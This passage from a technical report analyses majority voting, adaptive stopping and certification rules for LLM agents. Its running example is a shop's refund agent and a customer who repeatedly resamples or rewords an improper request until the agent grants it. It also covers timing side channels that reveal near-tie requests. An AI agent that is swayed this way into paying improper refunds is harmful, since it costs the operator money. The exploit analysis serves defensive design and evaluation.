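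An agent usually makes many decisions, and a resampler may need only one of them to change. *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics* (2024) considers N coins, with a verdict on each, and allows the list of verdicts to differ between two runs with probability at most ρ. If the number of tosses for each coin is fixed in advance, the total must be at least on the order of N²/(ρ²ε²), up to logarithmic factors, where ε is again the gap between the two biases to be told apart. Making each verdict repeatable on its own would take only about N/(ρ²ε²) tosses, but the chance that some verdict changes would then grow with N. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (Karbasi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies a program that learns which action to take in every situation. Its method for learning exactly the same set of actions on two runs needs a number of samples that grows with the cube of the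 number of situation–action pairs, whereas ordinary methods need a number that grows in direct proportion to the number of pairs.

The newest bounds apply to estimates rather than decisions. In *The Price of List Replicability* (2 November 2026), Chen, Bastan and colleagues study algorithms that estimate the biases of d coins, each to within ε. For any given set of biases, the algorithm's output must, with high probability, come from a list of at most L answers that does not depend on the tosses. Dixon and colleagues had already shown that d answers are too few and d + 1 are enough. Chen and colleagues show that with d + 1 answers, the total number of tosses must grow as d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and give a method that achieves this. The previous best method needed d³/ε² tosses, and estimating the biases with no limit on the list takes about d/ε².

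The total number of tosses falls as d²/(ε² log L) as the list gets longer, and once the list has 2^d answers, repeatability adds almost no tosses. The proof of the lower limit colours each combination of biases by the algorithm's most likely output. A result from topology then guarantees that some small region contains many colours, and in that region the algorithm needs many tosses to keep its output on a short list. With one coin, the possible biases form a line that has to change colour somewhere, much as G(p) has to cross one half.

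A resampler has less to gain from estimates than from verdicts. Every answer on Chen and colleagues' list is within ε of the truth, so choosing the most favourable answer instead of the least favourable changes any one estimate by at most 2ε. A verdict on a refund has no such limit, because it can switch from refuse to grant.

### Are near ties cheap?

Close calls may not matter much if an agent wavers only when little depends on the choice. For example, it might waver over a two-dollar refund but not over a two-thousand-dollar one. This report's own calculations, below, show how much protection voting gives under that assumption.

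Let Δ be the value that the shop loses if it grants an improper refund, and suppose

p = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ/τ)),

where τ, also measured in money, is the amount of noise in the agent's judgement. This is the sampling formula for two tokens, with money in place of token scores. A refund that costs nothing has p = 0.5, and p falls as the cost rises. If the headphones cost the shop $100 and p = 0.1, then τ is 100/ln 9, or about $45.50.

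The expected loss from one request is Δ·q(k). When Δ is small compared with τ, p is about 1/2 − Δ/(4τ), and for large k the normal approximation gives

q(k) ≈ Φ(−x), where x = Δ√k/(2τ)

and Φ(−x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −x. The expected loss is then (2τ/√k)·x·Φ(−x). The product x·Φ(−x) is largest at x = 0.75, where it equals 0.170, so the worst expected loss per request is about

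0.34τ/√k.

Larger refunds are granted too rarely to do more damage, and smaller ones are worth too little to do so. The table compares this formula with the exact binomial result.

| Votes, k | Worst expected loss, exact | 0.34τ/√k | Exact loss when τ = $45.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278τ | 0.340τ | $12.67 |
| 11 | 0.101τ | 0.103τ | $4.58 |
| 101 | 0.0338τ | 0.0338τ | $1.54 |
| 1,001 | 0.0107τ | 0.0107τ | $0.49 |

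With 11 votes, the worst request is one that would cost the shop about $20. A single sample grants it with probability p = 0.39, and the majority vote grants it 22% of the time.

Now let a resampler ask n times for the same refund, which the shop can pay only once. The chance of success stays high as long as q(k) is above roughly 1/n. By Hoeffding's bound, q(k) here falls roughly as exp(−kΔ²/(8τ²)). Setting that equal to 1/n and solving for Δ gives a worst loss of roughly

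τ√(8 ln n / k).

The derivation is valid only when k is large compared with ln n, because otherwise Δ is not small compared with τ. The next table checks the formula for 101 votes.

| Tries, n | Worst expected loss, exact | τ√(8 ln n / k) | Exact loss when τ = $45.50 | Same, with one sample and no vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36τ | 0.60τ | $16 | $154 |
| 10,000 | 0.66τ | 0.85τ | $30 | $351 |
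| 1,000,000 | 0.89τ | 1.05τ | $40 | $555 |

Hoeffding's bound overstates q(k), so the formula is too high by two thirds at a hundred tries and by about a fifth at a million. It works better as an upper limit than as an estimate. It does reflect how slowly the loss grows, since the exact figure rises only about two and a half times between a hundred tries and a million.

The reply is good under this assumption. There is still a request at p = 0.5, but the resampler gains nothing from it, and 101 votes cut the worst loss from a hundred tries by almost 90%.

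### When the reply fails

The reply depends on p falling as the cost rises, and there is little reason to expect that with language models. A model's token scores come from patterns in text, and the sampling procedure doesn't tie them to the shop's money. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used serious disputes from appeals courts, and the models still reversed their verdicts between runs.

Suppose a customer reports a fault two days after the return window closes, and the agent's p is 0.49 whether the item is a $20 cable or a $2,000 laptop. With 101 votes, a single request for the laptop costs the shop $840 on average, and at least one of ten requests almost always succeeds. Reducing the expected loss per request to the $1.54 in the first table would take about 25,000 votes. At p = 0.5, adding votes would not help, and the expected loss would stay at $1,000 per request.

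In an intermediate case, the agent judges costs in proportion to the price, so it might be as unsure about $200 on a laptop as about $2 on a cable. τ and the worst loss then both rise with the price, so a resampler would choose expensive items. A shop can check which case applies by measuring p at different prices while keeping the customer's story the same. If p barely changes, higher stakes do not protect the shop.

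Near ties can be a problem even if either answer is acceptable in a single case where the policy is unclear. If half of the unclear claims deserve a refund and every claimant keeps asking, the shop ends up paying nearly all of them.

Small losses also add up when a resampler can collect more than once. The table for repeated tries assumes a single payout, but a customer can place new orders or tell other people which story works. With 101 votes and τ = $45.50, the worst request costs the shop $1.54 on average, so 10,000 such requests on separate orders cost about $15,400. If each order allows a hundred tries, the total rises to about $163,000.

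Voting is a poor defence against this kind of repetition. When the resampler needs only one success, the number of votes, k, has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tries, n. When it gains from every success, its expected total gain is up to 0.34nτ/√k, so k has to grow with the square of n to keep that total constant. With ten times as many requests, each one needs a hundred times as many votes.

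## Which exploitable answers does voting leave in place or make worse?

Voting cannot remove an exploitable answer that the model gives in more than half of its samples, and it usually makes the agent more likely to return it.

A vote averages out differences between the samples on one request, but it has no effect on what the samples share, such as a misreading of the returns policy, the customer's choice of words, or an opening step that the agent wrote once and reused. In their survey of reasoning methods, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise say that more sampling may reduce random variation while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged.

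### Variation within and between requests

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, separates the two kinds of variation for decisions with two possible answers. Let Q be the probability that one sample is right on a request picked at random, so that Q = 1 − p for an improper refund request. Let μ be the average of Q, which is the agent's accuracy with a single sample. If each sample scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the variance of the score is μ(1 − μ), and it splits into two parts:

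μ(1 − μ) = Var(Q) + E[Q(1 − Q)].

Var(Q) measures how much requests differ from one another. Voting can only act on E[Q(1 − Q)], which measures how much the samples on a single request differ.

The two agents that Rabanser and colleagues contrast are the extremes of how variance can divide between and within tasks. Both are right 60% of the time, so each has a total variance of 0.24. The predictable agent is always right on some tasks (Q = 1) and always wrong on the others (Q = 0), so all of its variance lies between tasks and voting changes nothing. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of being right on each task (Q = 0.6), so all of its variance lies within tasks. Three votes raise its accuracy to 64.8%, and more votes bring it closer to 100%.

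With unlimited votes, each request ends up wholly right or wholly wrong, depending on which side of one half it started. Accuracy therefore approaches

P(Q > 1/2) + ½ P(Q = 1/2).

A request that the agent gets wrong 51% of the time counts against it as fully as one it gets wrong every time.

In some of Liu's tests, almost all of the variation was between requests rather than between samples of the same request. In one, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, judged whether a sentence answered a question, at a temperature of 0.2. Two samples disagreed on only 51 of 8,192 examples and were both wrong on 1,272, so when one sample was wrong, the other was wrong too 98% of the time. Liu calculated from the disagreement rate that three or five votes could raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

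A large gain from voting does not always mean higher accuracy overall. When Liu raised the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2 on another task, the gain from five votes rose from slightly below zero to 2.6 points. But accuracy with one sample fell from 65% to 60%, so five votes at the high temperature still did worse than one sample at the low one. The vote mostly removed noise that the higher temperature had added.

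### Accuracy that rises and then falls

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) reported how these fixed errors affect average accuracy. They had GPT-3.5 check 500 factual claims, choosing among four verdicts. As the number of calls per claim went from 2 to 1,000, accuracy first rose and then fell. On one hard claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so with enough calls the vote always returned the wrong one.

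They explain the curve with a simple mixture. Suppose there are two answers, a share α of requests is easy, with a probability r₁ above one half of a right answer, and the rest are hard, with a probability r₂ below one half. Extra votes help on the easy requests and hurt on the hard ones. If the easy requests lie further from one half than the hard ones (r₁ + r₂ > 1), the gains run out first. Accuracy then peaks at about

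k* = 2 ln[ (α/(1 − α)) · (2r₁ − 1)/(1 − 2r₂) ] / ln[ r₂(1 − r₂) / (r₁(1 − r₁)) ]

votes, provided that α is large enough for the first extra pair of votes to help at all. The published theorem has this last condition the wrong way round, but the paper's own simulations agree with the version given here.

Voting can also raise average accuracy while making most answers less reliable. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples on each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond and compared a vote over all of them with a single sample. The vote lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy on a few questions rose by as much as 70 points. Both models were small and found the questions very hard, so these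 shares are weak evidence about a current agent with a clear returns policy. But someone looking for a weak request would not care about the average, and accuracy on the worst-affected question fell by 47 points.

### A test with two samples per request

Liu's main result is a cheap way to check whether a short vote will help. Take a set of requests with known right answers and draw two samples on each. Let d be the share of requests on which exactly one of the two samples is right, and w the share on which both are wrong. A vote of three is certain to improve average accuracy, whatever the distribution of Q behind those two figures, exactly when

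d > 2w.

The reasoning is short when written in terms of p. Three votes change the chance of a wrong answer from p to 3p² − 2p³, a reduction of p(1 − p) − 2p²(1 − p). Averaged over requests, the first term is d/2. The second depends on the averages of p² and p³. The average of p² is w, but two samples per request cannot show the average of p³. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts a lower limit on it, w²/(w + d/2), since the average of p is w + d/2. Substituting this limit shows that the vote cuts the error rate by at least

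(d/2) · (d − 2w)/(d + 2w),

which is positive when d exceeds 2w.

Liu tried the test on fresh data with Phi-4-mini, a small model, at a temperature of 2. Out of 6,144 pairs of samples, 1,770 pairs disagreed, and in 709 pairs both samples were wrong. These counts pass the test. The formula guarantees a gain of at least 1.6 points, or 0.7 after allowing for sampling error. When Liu drew a third sample on 1,024 of the examples, the actual gain was 4.65 points.

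Voting can still help in a setting that fails the test, as it did in several of Liu's. A pass applies only to the average, so voting may still make some requests worse. Two samples can also be enough to estimate the effect of three votes closely, but not the effect of many votes. For example, if average accuracy is one half and almost every request is a near tie, three votes change accuracy very little, but unlimited votes could move it almost anywhere between 0 and 100%, depending on how many requests have an accuracy above one half and how many below.

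Comparing models by single-sample accuracy can mislead for similar reasons. In one of Liu's comparisons, Phi-4-mini trailed Llama 3.1-8B by 0.9 points with one sample and led it by 1.0 after five votes. A shop choosing a model for its refund agent should compare candidates at the number of votes it plans to use.

### Rewording the request

Yagubyan's rewording test suggested that a customer who rewrites the headphone story changes p as well as getting a new sample. A larger experiment separates the effects of wording and sampling.

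Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, asked four models 402 questions, each in seven equivalent wordings, and took five samples per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when the wordings differed than when the wording was the same. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%. The difference between those rates comes from the wording. It makes up about 60% of the disagreement between reworded attempts, and taking a vote on each wording cannot remove it.

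Faghih and colleagues also compared five attempts in five different wordings with five attempts in a single wording. Varying the wording lowered the chance that all five were correct by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points. It therefore raised the chance of at least one wrong answer, which is all a resampler needs, by the same amount.

Liu's limit for unlimited votes concerns different requests, but this report applies it to different wordings of one request. Suppose each try uses a wording picked at random from the many ways of making one improper request, and p varies between wordings. As the number of votes grows, the agent grants the refund on every wording with p above one half and refuses it on every wording with p below one half. The chance that a try succeeds therefore settles at the share of wordings for which the exploitable answer is the most common one, and extra votes cannot lower that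 share.

Suppose 2% of wordings have p = 0.7, perhaps because they happen to make the late return sound like a fault claim, and the other 98% have p = 0.05. The average p is 0.063.

| Votes per try, k | Chance that a random wording gets the refund | Success over 100 random wordings | Success over 100 tries of one wording with p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 7 | 1.8% | 83% | 1.9% |
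| 21 | 1.9% | 86% | 0.00001% |
| Unlimited | 2.0% | 87% | 0% |

With 21 votes, a customer who keeps sending one ordinary wording has almost no chance of getting the refund, but one who tries a hundred wordings will probably get it. Each new wording has about a one in 51 chance of succeeding, whereas the binomial formula applied to the average p gives one in 83 million.

In this example, only about 14% of the variance comes from the wording, but that is enough for the resampler to exploit. A shop could easily overlook this, because the other 86% comes from sampling and the shop might expect a vote to solve most of the problem.

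In this example the success rate is lowest at seven votes, as the formula from Chen and colleagues predicts (k* = 6.3, and the nearest odd number is 7). It dips slightly below the floor because seven votes still produce a refusal for some of the requests with p = 0.7. Those requests contribute 1.4% with a single sample, and voting only increases their contribution, so the success rate can never go below 1.4%.

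Voting also makes a successful wording more reliable. A wording with p = 0.7 works 70% of the time without a vote and 97% of the time with 21 votes, so the customer can reuse it on later orders or pass it on to others with little risk of a refusal.

The 2% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the corresponding share for a refund agent. A shop could estimate it by generating many wordings of each improper request and running the agent on them. Two samples per wording are enough for an upper limit. If the average p is well below one half, Liu's bounds put the floor at no more than

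Var(p) / (Var(p) + (1/2 − p̄)²),

where p̄ is the average p and the variance is taken across wordings. (The formula requires the two samples to be both exploitable no more than half as often as a single one is.) In the example, this gives 4.2%, about twice the true floor. The shop would need a much lower figure to be safe. To keep a resampler's success over 100 random wordings below 5%, fewer than one wording in about 1,950 can have an exploitable mode. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 5,800 random wordings without a single bad one.

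Someone who repeatedly rewords a request would not choose the wordings at random. They will explore fewer possibilities than the calculation assumes if they make small changes to one story, but they can do much better than chance if they learn which details help.

Running the agent repeatedly on one wording does not show how much its answers depend on that wording. *When Stability Fails (2026)* compared two similar instructions for picking 20 genes from the same data. Some models gave nearly the same list each time they ran on one instruction, but the lists for the two instructions overlapped very little. The instructions differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been responding to a real difference. An agent reading two versions of a customer's story might also be responding to a real difference between them.

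The agent could itself paraphrase the request afresh for each sample before voting. If every paraphrase in the example were a new random draw from all the wordings, each vote would have p = 0.063 whatever the customer wrote, and 21 votes would reduce the chance of a refund to one in 83 million, as the simple formula predicts. This works only if paraphrasing removes whatever made the wording persuasive, and any faithful paraphrase would keep a claim about a fault.

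Some evidence suggests that voting across wordings makes decisions more consistent. *What Is Actually Being Annotated? (2026)* used it to label social science texts, and its agreement score rose to 0.95 with ten differently worded instructions per label. The study warns, however, that more consistent labels are not necessarily more correct. Liu's test with Phi-4-mini also picked a wording at random for each sample. A majority vote over three samples reached 81.2% accuracy, while a single sample with the most direct wording reached 84.3% on the same examples. Poor paraphrases can therefore lower accuracy by more than voting raises it.

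### When wrong answers coincide

Reasoning before answering changes which errors the samples share. Althoubi tested this with Qwen3, an open model family that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. Both modes use the same weights (the numbers fixed by training). Earlier comparisons had used a different model for each mode, so differences in training could have explained the results. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, in both modes, and added four other models as a check. Each of these eight configurations answered 1,171 mathematics and multiple-choice problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

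For a problem with n wrong samples, of which n_a give the answer a, Althoubi calculated

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the wrong answers a.

C is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Average C was higher with reasoning on than off in all ten comparisons, which covered two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, average C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on open-ended mathematics problems, while the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. On GPQA-Diamond, where both modes had the same four options, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77.

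Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the problems they still got wrong may just have been those with a tempting wrong answer. To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, and the other nine all showed a difference in the same direction. Most of the nine were too small to be conclusive individually, so the evidence is their agreement.

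When a question has many possible answers, voting works less well if the agent's errors coincide. A right answer given 40% of the time wins the vote if the wrong answers are scattered, but loses if the other 60% of samples all give the same wrong answer.

But reasoning also left far fewer problems where this could matter. Althoubi counted the problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, and their share fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it. The drop was largest on competition mathematics, where the smaller model's share fell from 80% to 17%, and smallest on GPQA-Diamond, where its share fell from 47% to 34%.

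The two effects roughly cancelled in overall accuracy. On the open-ended mathematics problems, voting over eight samples instead of one cut the error rate by a quarter, both for the models that reasoned and for those that did not. On problems where only a minority of samples were right, the vote still picked the right answer 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without. The lower rate with reasoning fits the idea that voting works less well when wrong samples agree, but there were too few such problems to be sure.

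For the headphone refund, where all wrong answers are the same anyway, only the second effect matters. If it carries over from mathematics to returns policies, turning reasoning on would remove many of the exploitable modes that voting cannot. Reasoning may help less against a customer who rewords the request. When Faghih and colleagues turned it on in Qwen3 models for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the share of questions the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 percentage points.

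Agreement among samples does little to identify the remaining requests. On the questions where the samples agreed most in Bahuguna's data, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Guessing among four options would give 25%. Althoubi suggests that reasoning causes this by concentrating errors on one answer, but that cannot be the whole explanation because neither of Bahuguna's models has a reasoning mode.

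Giving more weight to confident samples does not help much either. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods with eight model configurations on five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations did significantly better than a plain majority vote. Weighted and plain voting gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### Samples that share an opening

An agent can also create shared errors itself. The agent described earlier does this by continuing all eleven chains from a single opening step. One opening in ten dwells on loyalty, and p is 0.82 after those openings and 0.02 after the rest. As a result, the vote pays out 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.03% if each chain had its own independent opening.

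Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, give a formula for how little such samples add. Let ρ be the correlation between two chains from the same opening, which is the variance of p across openings divided by the total variance. For estimating the agent's average behaviour, k chains are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ. In the example, the variance across openings is 0.0576 out of a total of 0.09, so ρ is 0.64. Eleven chains are worth about 1.5 independent samples, and no number of chains from one opening is worth more than 1.6.

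The shared opening also makes the agent look more stable than it is. About 72% of the time, all eleven chains refuse, compared with 31% if they were independent. A shop that judged the agent by how often its samples agree would prefer the design with the shared opening, even though it pays out more than 300 times as often.

The same problem affects rules that stop sampling once the evidence looks strong enough. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe study a rule that works like a bet. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1 + λ when a sample gives the favoured answer and by 1 − λ when it doesn't, and stops when the stake reaches 20. If the favoured answer does not have a majority and the samples are independent, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In the version they tested, which averages over several values of λ, ten agreeing samples in a row are enough to stop the sampling.

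When chains share an opening, the guarantee covers only what the model does after that opening. If the opening dwells on loyalty, most chains grant the refund, and the rule will almost always certify "grant" as the majority answer. That is the correct majority for chains from that opening, but not for the agent overall. For an agent that refuses nine times out of ten overall, this happens on about one try in ten, twice the nominal error rate. Sampling more chains from the same opening only strengthens the misleading result.

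Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured how much Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, varied between problems, and found ρ to be 0.44 on grade-school mathematics and 0.48 on competition problems. They did not measure the correlation caused by shared openings in a real model. On the competition problems, the rule certified a majority answer for 24% of the problems, although the model's favoured answer received less than half of the samples on average. Those certificates were valid for the individual problems, but it would have been a mistake to treat them as evidence that the model was reliable on the whole set.

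Writing a separate opening for each chain removes the correlation. The chains can safely share the stored computation for the request, which is the same for all of them, but not any text the model has sampled. Liu showed that a cache can hide randomness in testing. The cache returned each generated answer three times in a row, so the first two samples always agreed and the two-sample test detected no randomness. A shop should therefore run the complete vote repeatedly, with caches of earlier answers switched off, and count how often the final decision changes.

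## What does voting cost, and how many votes are worth buying?

At current list prices, taking a majority vote over eleven samples on the headphone request costs about eight times as much as taking a single sample. Stopping once one answer is clearly ahead can halve that cost. Three samples may be enough to protect a $100 refund, while a possible loss of $10,000 justifies about eleven. The stopping probabilities, best sample counts and break-even points below are this report's own calculations.

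### Tokens, prices and delay

A vote of k samples generates about k times as many tokens as a single answer. Hong, Guo and colleagues say in *Slim-SC* that this order-of-magnitude overhead limits the use of self-consistency. But all k samples share the same prompt, so the provider can process it once and reuse the stored result.

Suppose the returns policy, order record and customer's message total 3,000 tokens, and each sample contains 1,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict. OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Reusing stored input costs $1 per million tokens. The AWS page, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists $12.50 per million tokens for storing the input for 30 minutes. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, costs $2 per million tokens for input, $0.20 for stored input and $10 for output.

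| Votes, k | GPT-6 Astra, prompt processed every time | GPT-6 Astra, prompt shared | GPT-6 Sol, prompt shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.08 | – | $0.016 |
| 5 | $0.40 | $0.30 | $0.058 |
| 11 | $0.88 | $0.62 | $0.12 |
| 21 | $1.68 | $1.15 | $0.23 |

Sharing the prompt saves money from the second sample onwards, but this matters much less when the model reasons at length. If each sample wrote 10,000 tokens, eleven votes on GPT-6 Astra would cost $5.57 with a shared prompt, or 10.5 times the price of one sample. If the software sends all eleven calls at once, some may arrive before the provider has stored the prompt, and the shop then pays the full input price for them.

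When eleven samples run in parallel, a vote that waits for all of them takes as long as the slowest. If one sample in ten runs for more than 30 seconds, the vote will take more than 30 seconds 69% of the time. The agent can avoid most of this wait by answering as soon as six samples agree, because the other five cannot change the result. At p = 0.1, six samples usually agree by the time the sixth or seventh finishes.

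Voting adds to the cost of honest customers' requests too, because the agent cannot tell in advance which requests are hostile. If a sample costs one cent and 1% of requests are hostile, moving from one vote to eleven adds ten cents per request, which works out to $10 for each hostile request.

### Stopping once one answer leads

With adaptive stopping, the agent draws samples one at a time until one answer has a large enough lead. The simplest version stops when either "grant" or "refuse" is ahead by a set number of votes, *a*. MAKER, the system for million-step tasks described earlier, uses a rule of this kind.

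The chance of a wrong refund follows from pairing off the possible runs of samples. Take any run that ends with "grant" ahead by a, and swap every grant for a refusal and every refusal for a grant. The new run ends with "refuse" ahead by a. It has a more refusals and a fewer grants than the original, so it is ((1 − p)/p)^a times as likely. Every run that ends in a refund has such a partner, so the total probabilities of the two outcomes have the same ratio. The chance of a refund is therefore

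1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^a).

If this chance is e, the final lead of "refuse" over "grant" averages a(1 − 2e). Each sample adds an average of 1 − 2p to that lead, so the average number of votes is a(1 − 2e)/(1 − 2p).

| Lead required, a | Chance of refund, p = 0.1 | Average votes | Success in 1,000 tries | Chance of refund, p = 0.4 | Average votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.012 | 2.4 | about 100% | 31% | 3.8 |
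| 3 | 0.0014 | 3.7 | 75% | 23% | 8.1 |
| 4 | 0.00015 | 5.0 | 14% | 16% | 13 |
| 6 | 0.000002 | 7.5 | 0.2% | 8% | 25 |

With a required lead of three votes, the agent gives the wrong answer about once in 730 requests. That looks strict in ordinary testing, but a script that keeps asking has an even chance of success after about 500 tries. Raising the lead to six adds fewer than four samples per request on average, and the script then needs more than 700 times as many tries.

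At p = 0.1, a fixed vote with a similar error rate takes 21 samples. An agent that draws those votes one at a time can stop once eleven agree, which takes about 12 samples on average and leaves the result unchanged. The lead rule therefore cuts the average from about 12 samples to 7.5, rather than from 21. At p = 0.4, the lead rule takes about 25 samples on average and errs 8% of the time, while a fixed vote of 25 errs 15% of the time.

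The agent can save time by drawing samples in parallel batches instead of one after another. No answer can lead by six before the sixth sample, so the agent can draw the first six at once without wasting any. At p = 0.1, all six are refusals 53% of the time, and the vote ends there. Otherwise, the agent draws as many more samples as the leading answer needs to reach a lead of six, and repeats this until an answer gets there.

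However, adaptive stopping can leak information through response times. A request with p = 0.4 needs more than three times as many samples as one with p = 0.1, so a slow refusal suggests a near tie. A resampler could use this to find the requests most worth repeating. The shop can prevent this by delaying fast replies, but that gives up the time adaptive stopping saved.

The two answers don't need the same lead. A shop that loses little by refusing could stop at a lead of two for "refuse" and still require six for "grant". With r = (1 − p)/p, and leads of b for "refuse" and a for "grant", the standard gambler's-ruin formula gives the chance of a refund as

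(r^b − 1) / (r^(a+b) − 1).

At p = 0.1, the chance of a refund is still about 0.000002, but the average number of votes falls from 7.5 to 2.5. At p = 0.4, the chance of a refund falls from 8% to 5%, and the agent takes 8 votes instead of 25. However, the agent also refuses more customers who deserve a refund. If each sample grants their request with probability 0.9, the agent wrongly refuses 1.2% of them, compared with almost none under equal leads.

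### Methods that save samples

Published stopping rules mostly aim to match the accuracy of a long vote with fewer samples. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, cut the number of samples by up to 7.9 times while losing less than 0.1% in accuracy. According to Feng and colleagues, it starts from a uniform prior, computes the probability that the runner-up is actually the more likely of the two leading answers, and stops when that probability falls below a threshold.

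With a threshold of 5%, four identical samples are enough to stop, but the chance of a wrong decision can still exceed 5%. At p = 0.49, the first four samples all grant the refund 5.8% of the time, and when they don't, the rule can still stop on "grant" later. At p = 0.1, the rule grants the refund about once in 10,000 tries, which is a low rate, but someone could use a script to ask that many times.

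A related method, Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, draws samples in blocks and stops when a whole block agrees. With two possible answers, blocks of size w and no cap on the number of blocks, it has exactly the same chance of a wrong refund as the lead rule with a = w. But it takes more samples. At p = 0.1, blocks of five use 8.5 samples on average, compared with 6.3 for a lead of five.

Feng and colleagues' own method, Blend-ASC, shares a budget of samples among many questions. It ranks the questions by two measures of uncertainty and gives the next sample to the one ranked highest. It relies mainly on Adaptive-Consistency's measure early in the run, then shifts to a measure with better long-run guarantees. At a temperature of 0.8, it matched the error of a 64-sample vote with 6.8 times fewer samples on average. The number it needed ranged from 6 per question for a mathematics model on grade-school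 problems to 26 for a small general model on hard science questions. At a temperature of 1, the average saving fell to between three and four times.

These figures count only questions where the model's most common answer was correct. Blend-ASC also needs a batch of questions to divide its samples among, whereas a shop has to answer each customer as they arrive. Matching the average error of a 64-sample vote does not limit the error on any one request.

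### Methods that limit the error

Other rules guarantee at most an ε chance of returning an answer other than the mode, even though the program checks after every sample. One is the Martingale Majority Certificate, from Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's *Certified Self-Consistency* (2025). It uses the same kind of bet as the rule that Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe tested. One stake grows when the leading answer beats the runner-up, and another grows when it beats all the remaining answers combined. Sampling stops once both stakes reach 1/ε.

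The guarantee saved few samples in tests. With at most 100 samples per problem and ε = 0.1, the rule used an average of 74.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition problems, and accuracy stayed at 62.2%. Loosening ε to 0.4 reduced the average only to 73.1, probably because many problems used the whole budget without reaching a certificate at either level. Further training the model on its own majority answers lowered the average to 67.2 at ε = 0.1.

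Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, give a formula for how many samples any such rule needs as ε becomes small. With two answers, it is

ln(1/ε) / (p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))).

The next table compares this minimum with the lead rule. An ε of 0.005% would limit a resampler's chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand tries to 5%.

| Probability of the less common answer | Lead of six, average votes | Lead of six, error | Certificate with ε = 5% | Certificate with ε = 0.005% |
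|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.0002% | 8 votes | 27 votes |
| 0.4 | 25 | 8% | 150 votes | 490 votes |
| 0.49 | 36 | 44% | 15,000 votes | 50,000 votes |

The lead rule needs few samples because it stops early on near ties, where its answer is close to a coin toss. A certificate has to keep sampling in those cases because it keeps the same limit on error at every p. When p is low, its actual error rate is also far below the nominal ε. With two possible answers, a bet spread evenly over all possible leads needs seven identical samples to reach 20, the level for ε = 5%. At p = 0.1, the chance of seven grants in a row is one in ten million.

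The guarantee in *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) suits a refund agent particularly well. CITE tests one answer chosen in advance and certifies it only if it is more likely than every other answer. A shop could test "grant" and pay only if that answer is certified. On any request where refusal is at least as likely, the chance that any one try ever leads to a payment is at most ε, whatever p is. If the samples run out first, the agent refuses or passes the request to a human. This also solves the problem of near ties on the refusal side, though some customers whose claims the agent only narrowly favours will never get a certificate.

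CITE also allows for answers that have not yet appeared, which matters when models write free text. In one simulation with many possible answers, it certified the most common one 93% of the time within 512 samples, while the Martingale Majority Certificate certified it at most 0.2% of the time with up to 2,048 samples. On a benchmark of emergency-room decisions, CITE certified at least 98% of Qwen3-30B's most common answers at ε = 0.05, after about 12 samples on average.

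Ota and colleagues also used their method to try to certify the runner-up, the error that someone asking repeatedly would hope for. Across all the methods they tested, the highest rate of false certificates was 5.2%, on the emergency-room benchmark with another model; the rate was at most 1.2% elsewhere. The 5.2% is within sampling error of the permitted 5%, so on the worst request an attacker may succeed on the full 5% of tries. An operator that expects a thousand tries therefore has to divide its permitted error rate, ε, by a thousand. This roughly triples the number of samples, which grows only with ln(1/ε).

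*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a third outcome, in which the program declines to answer because its budget is too small. The paper proves that distinguishing two opposite majorities with lead Δ takes at least c·ln(1/δ)/Δ² samples on average, where δ is the permitted error and c is a constant. Any rule that stays within the permitted error therefore needs many samples to settle a near tie. The method has a certified mode with a guarantee and a practical mode without one. On grade-school mathematics, the practical mode drew 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight, but it declined to answer 18.8% of the questions.

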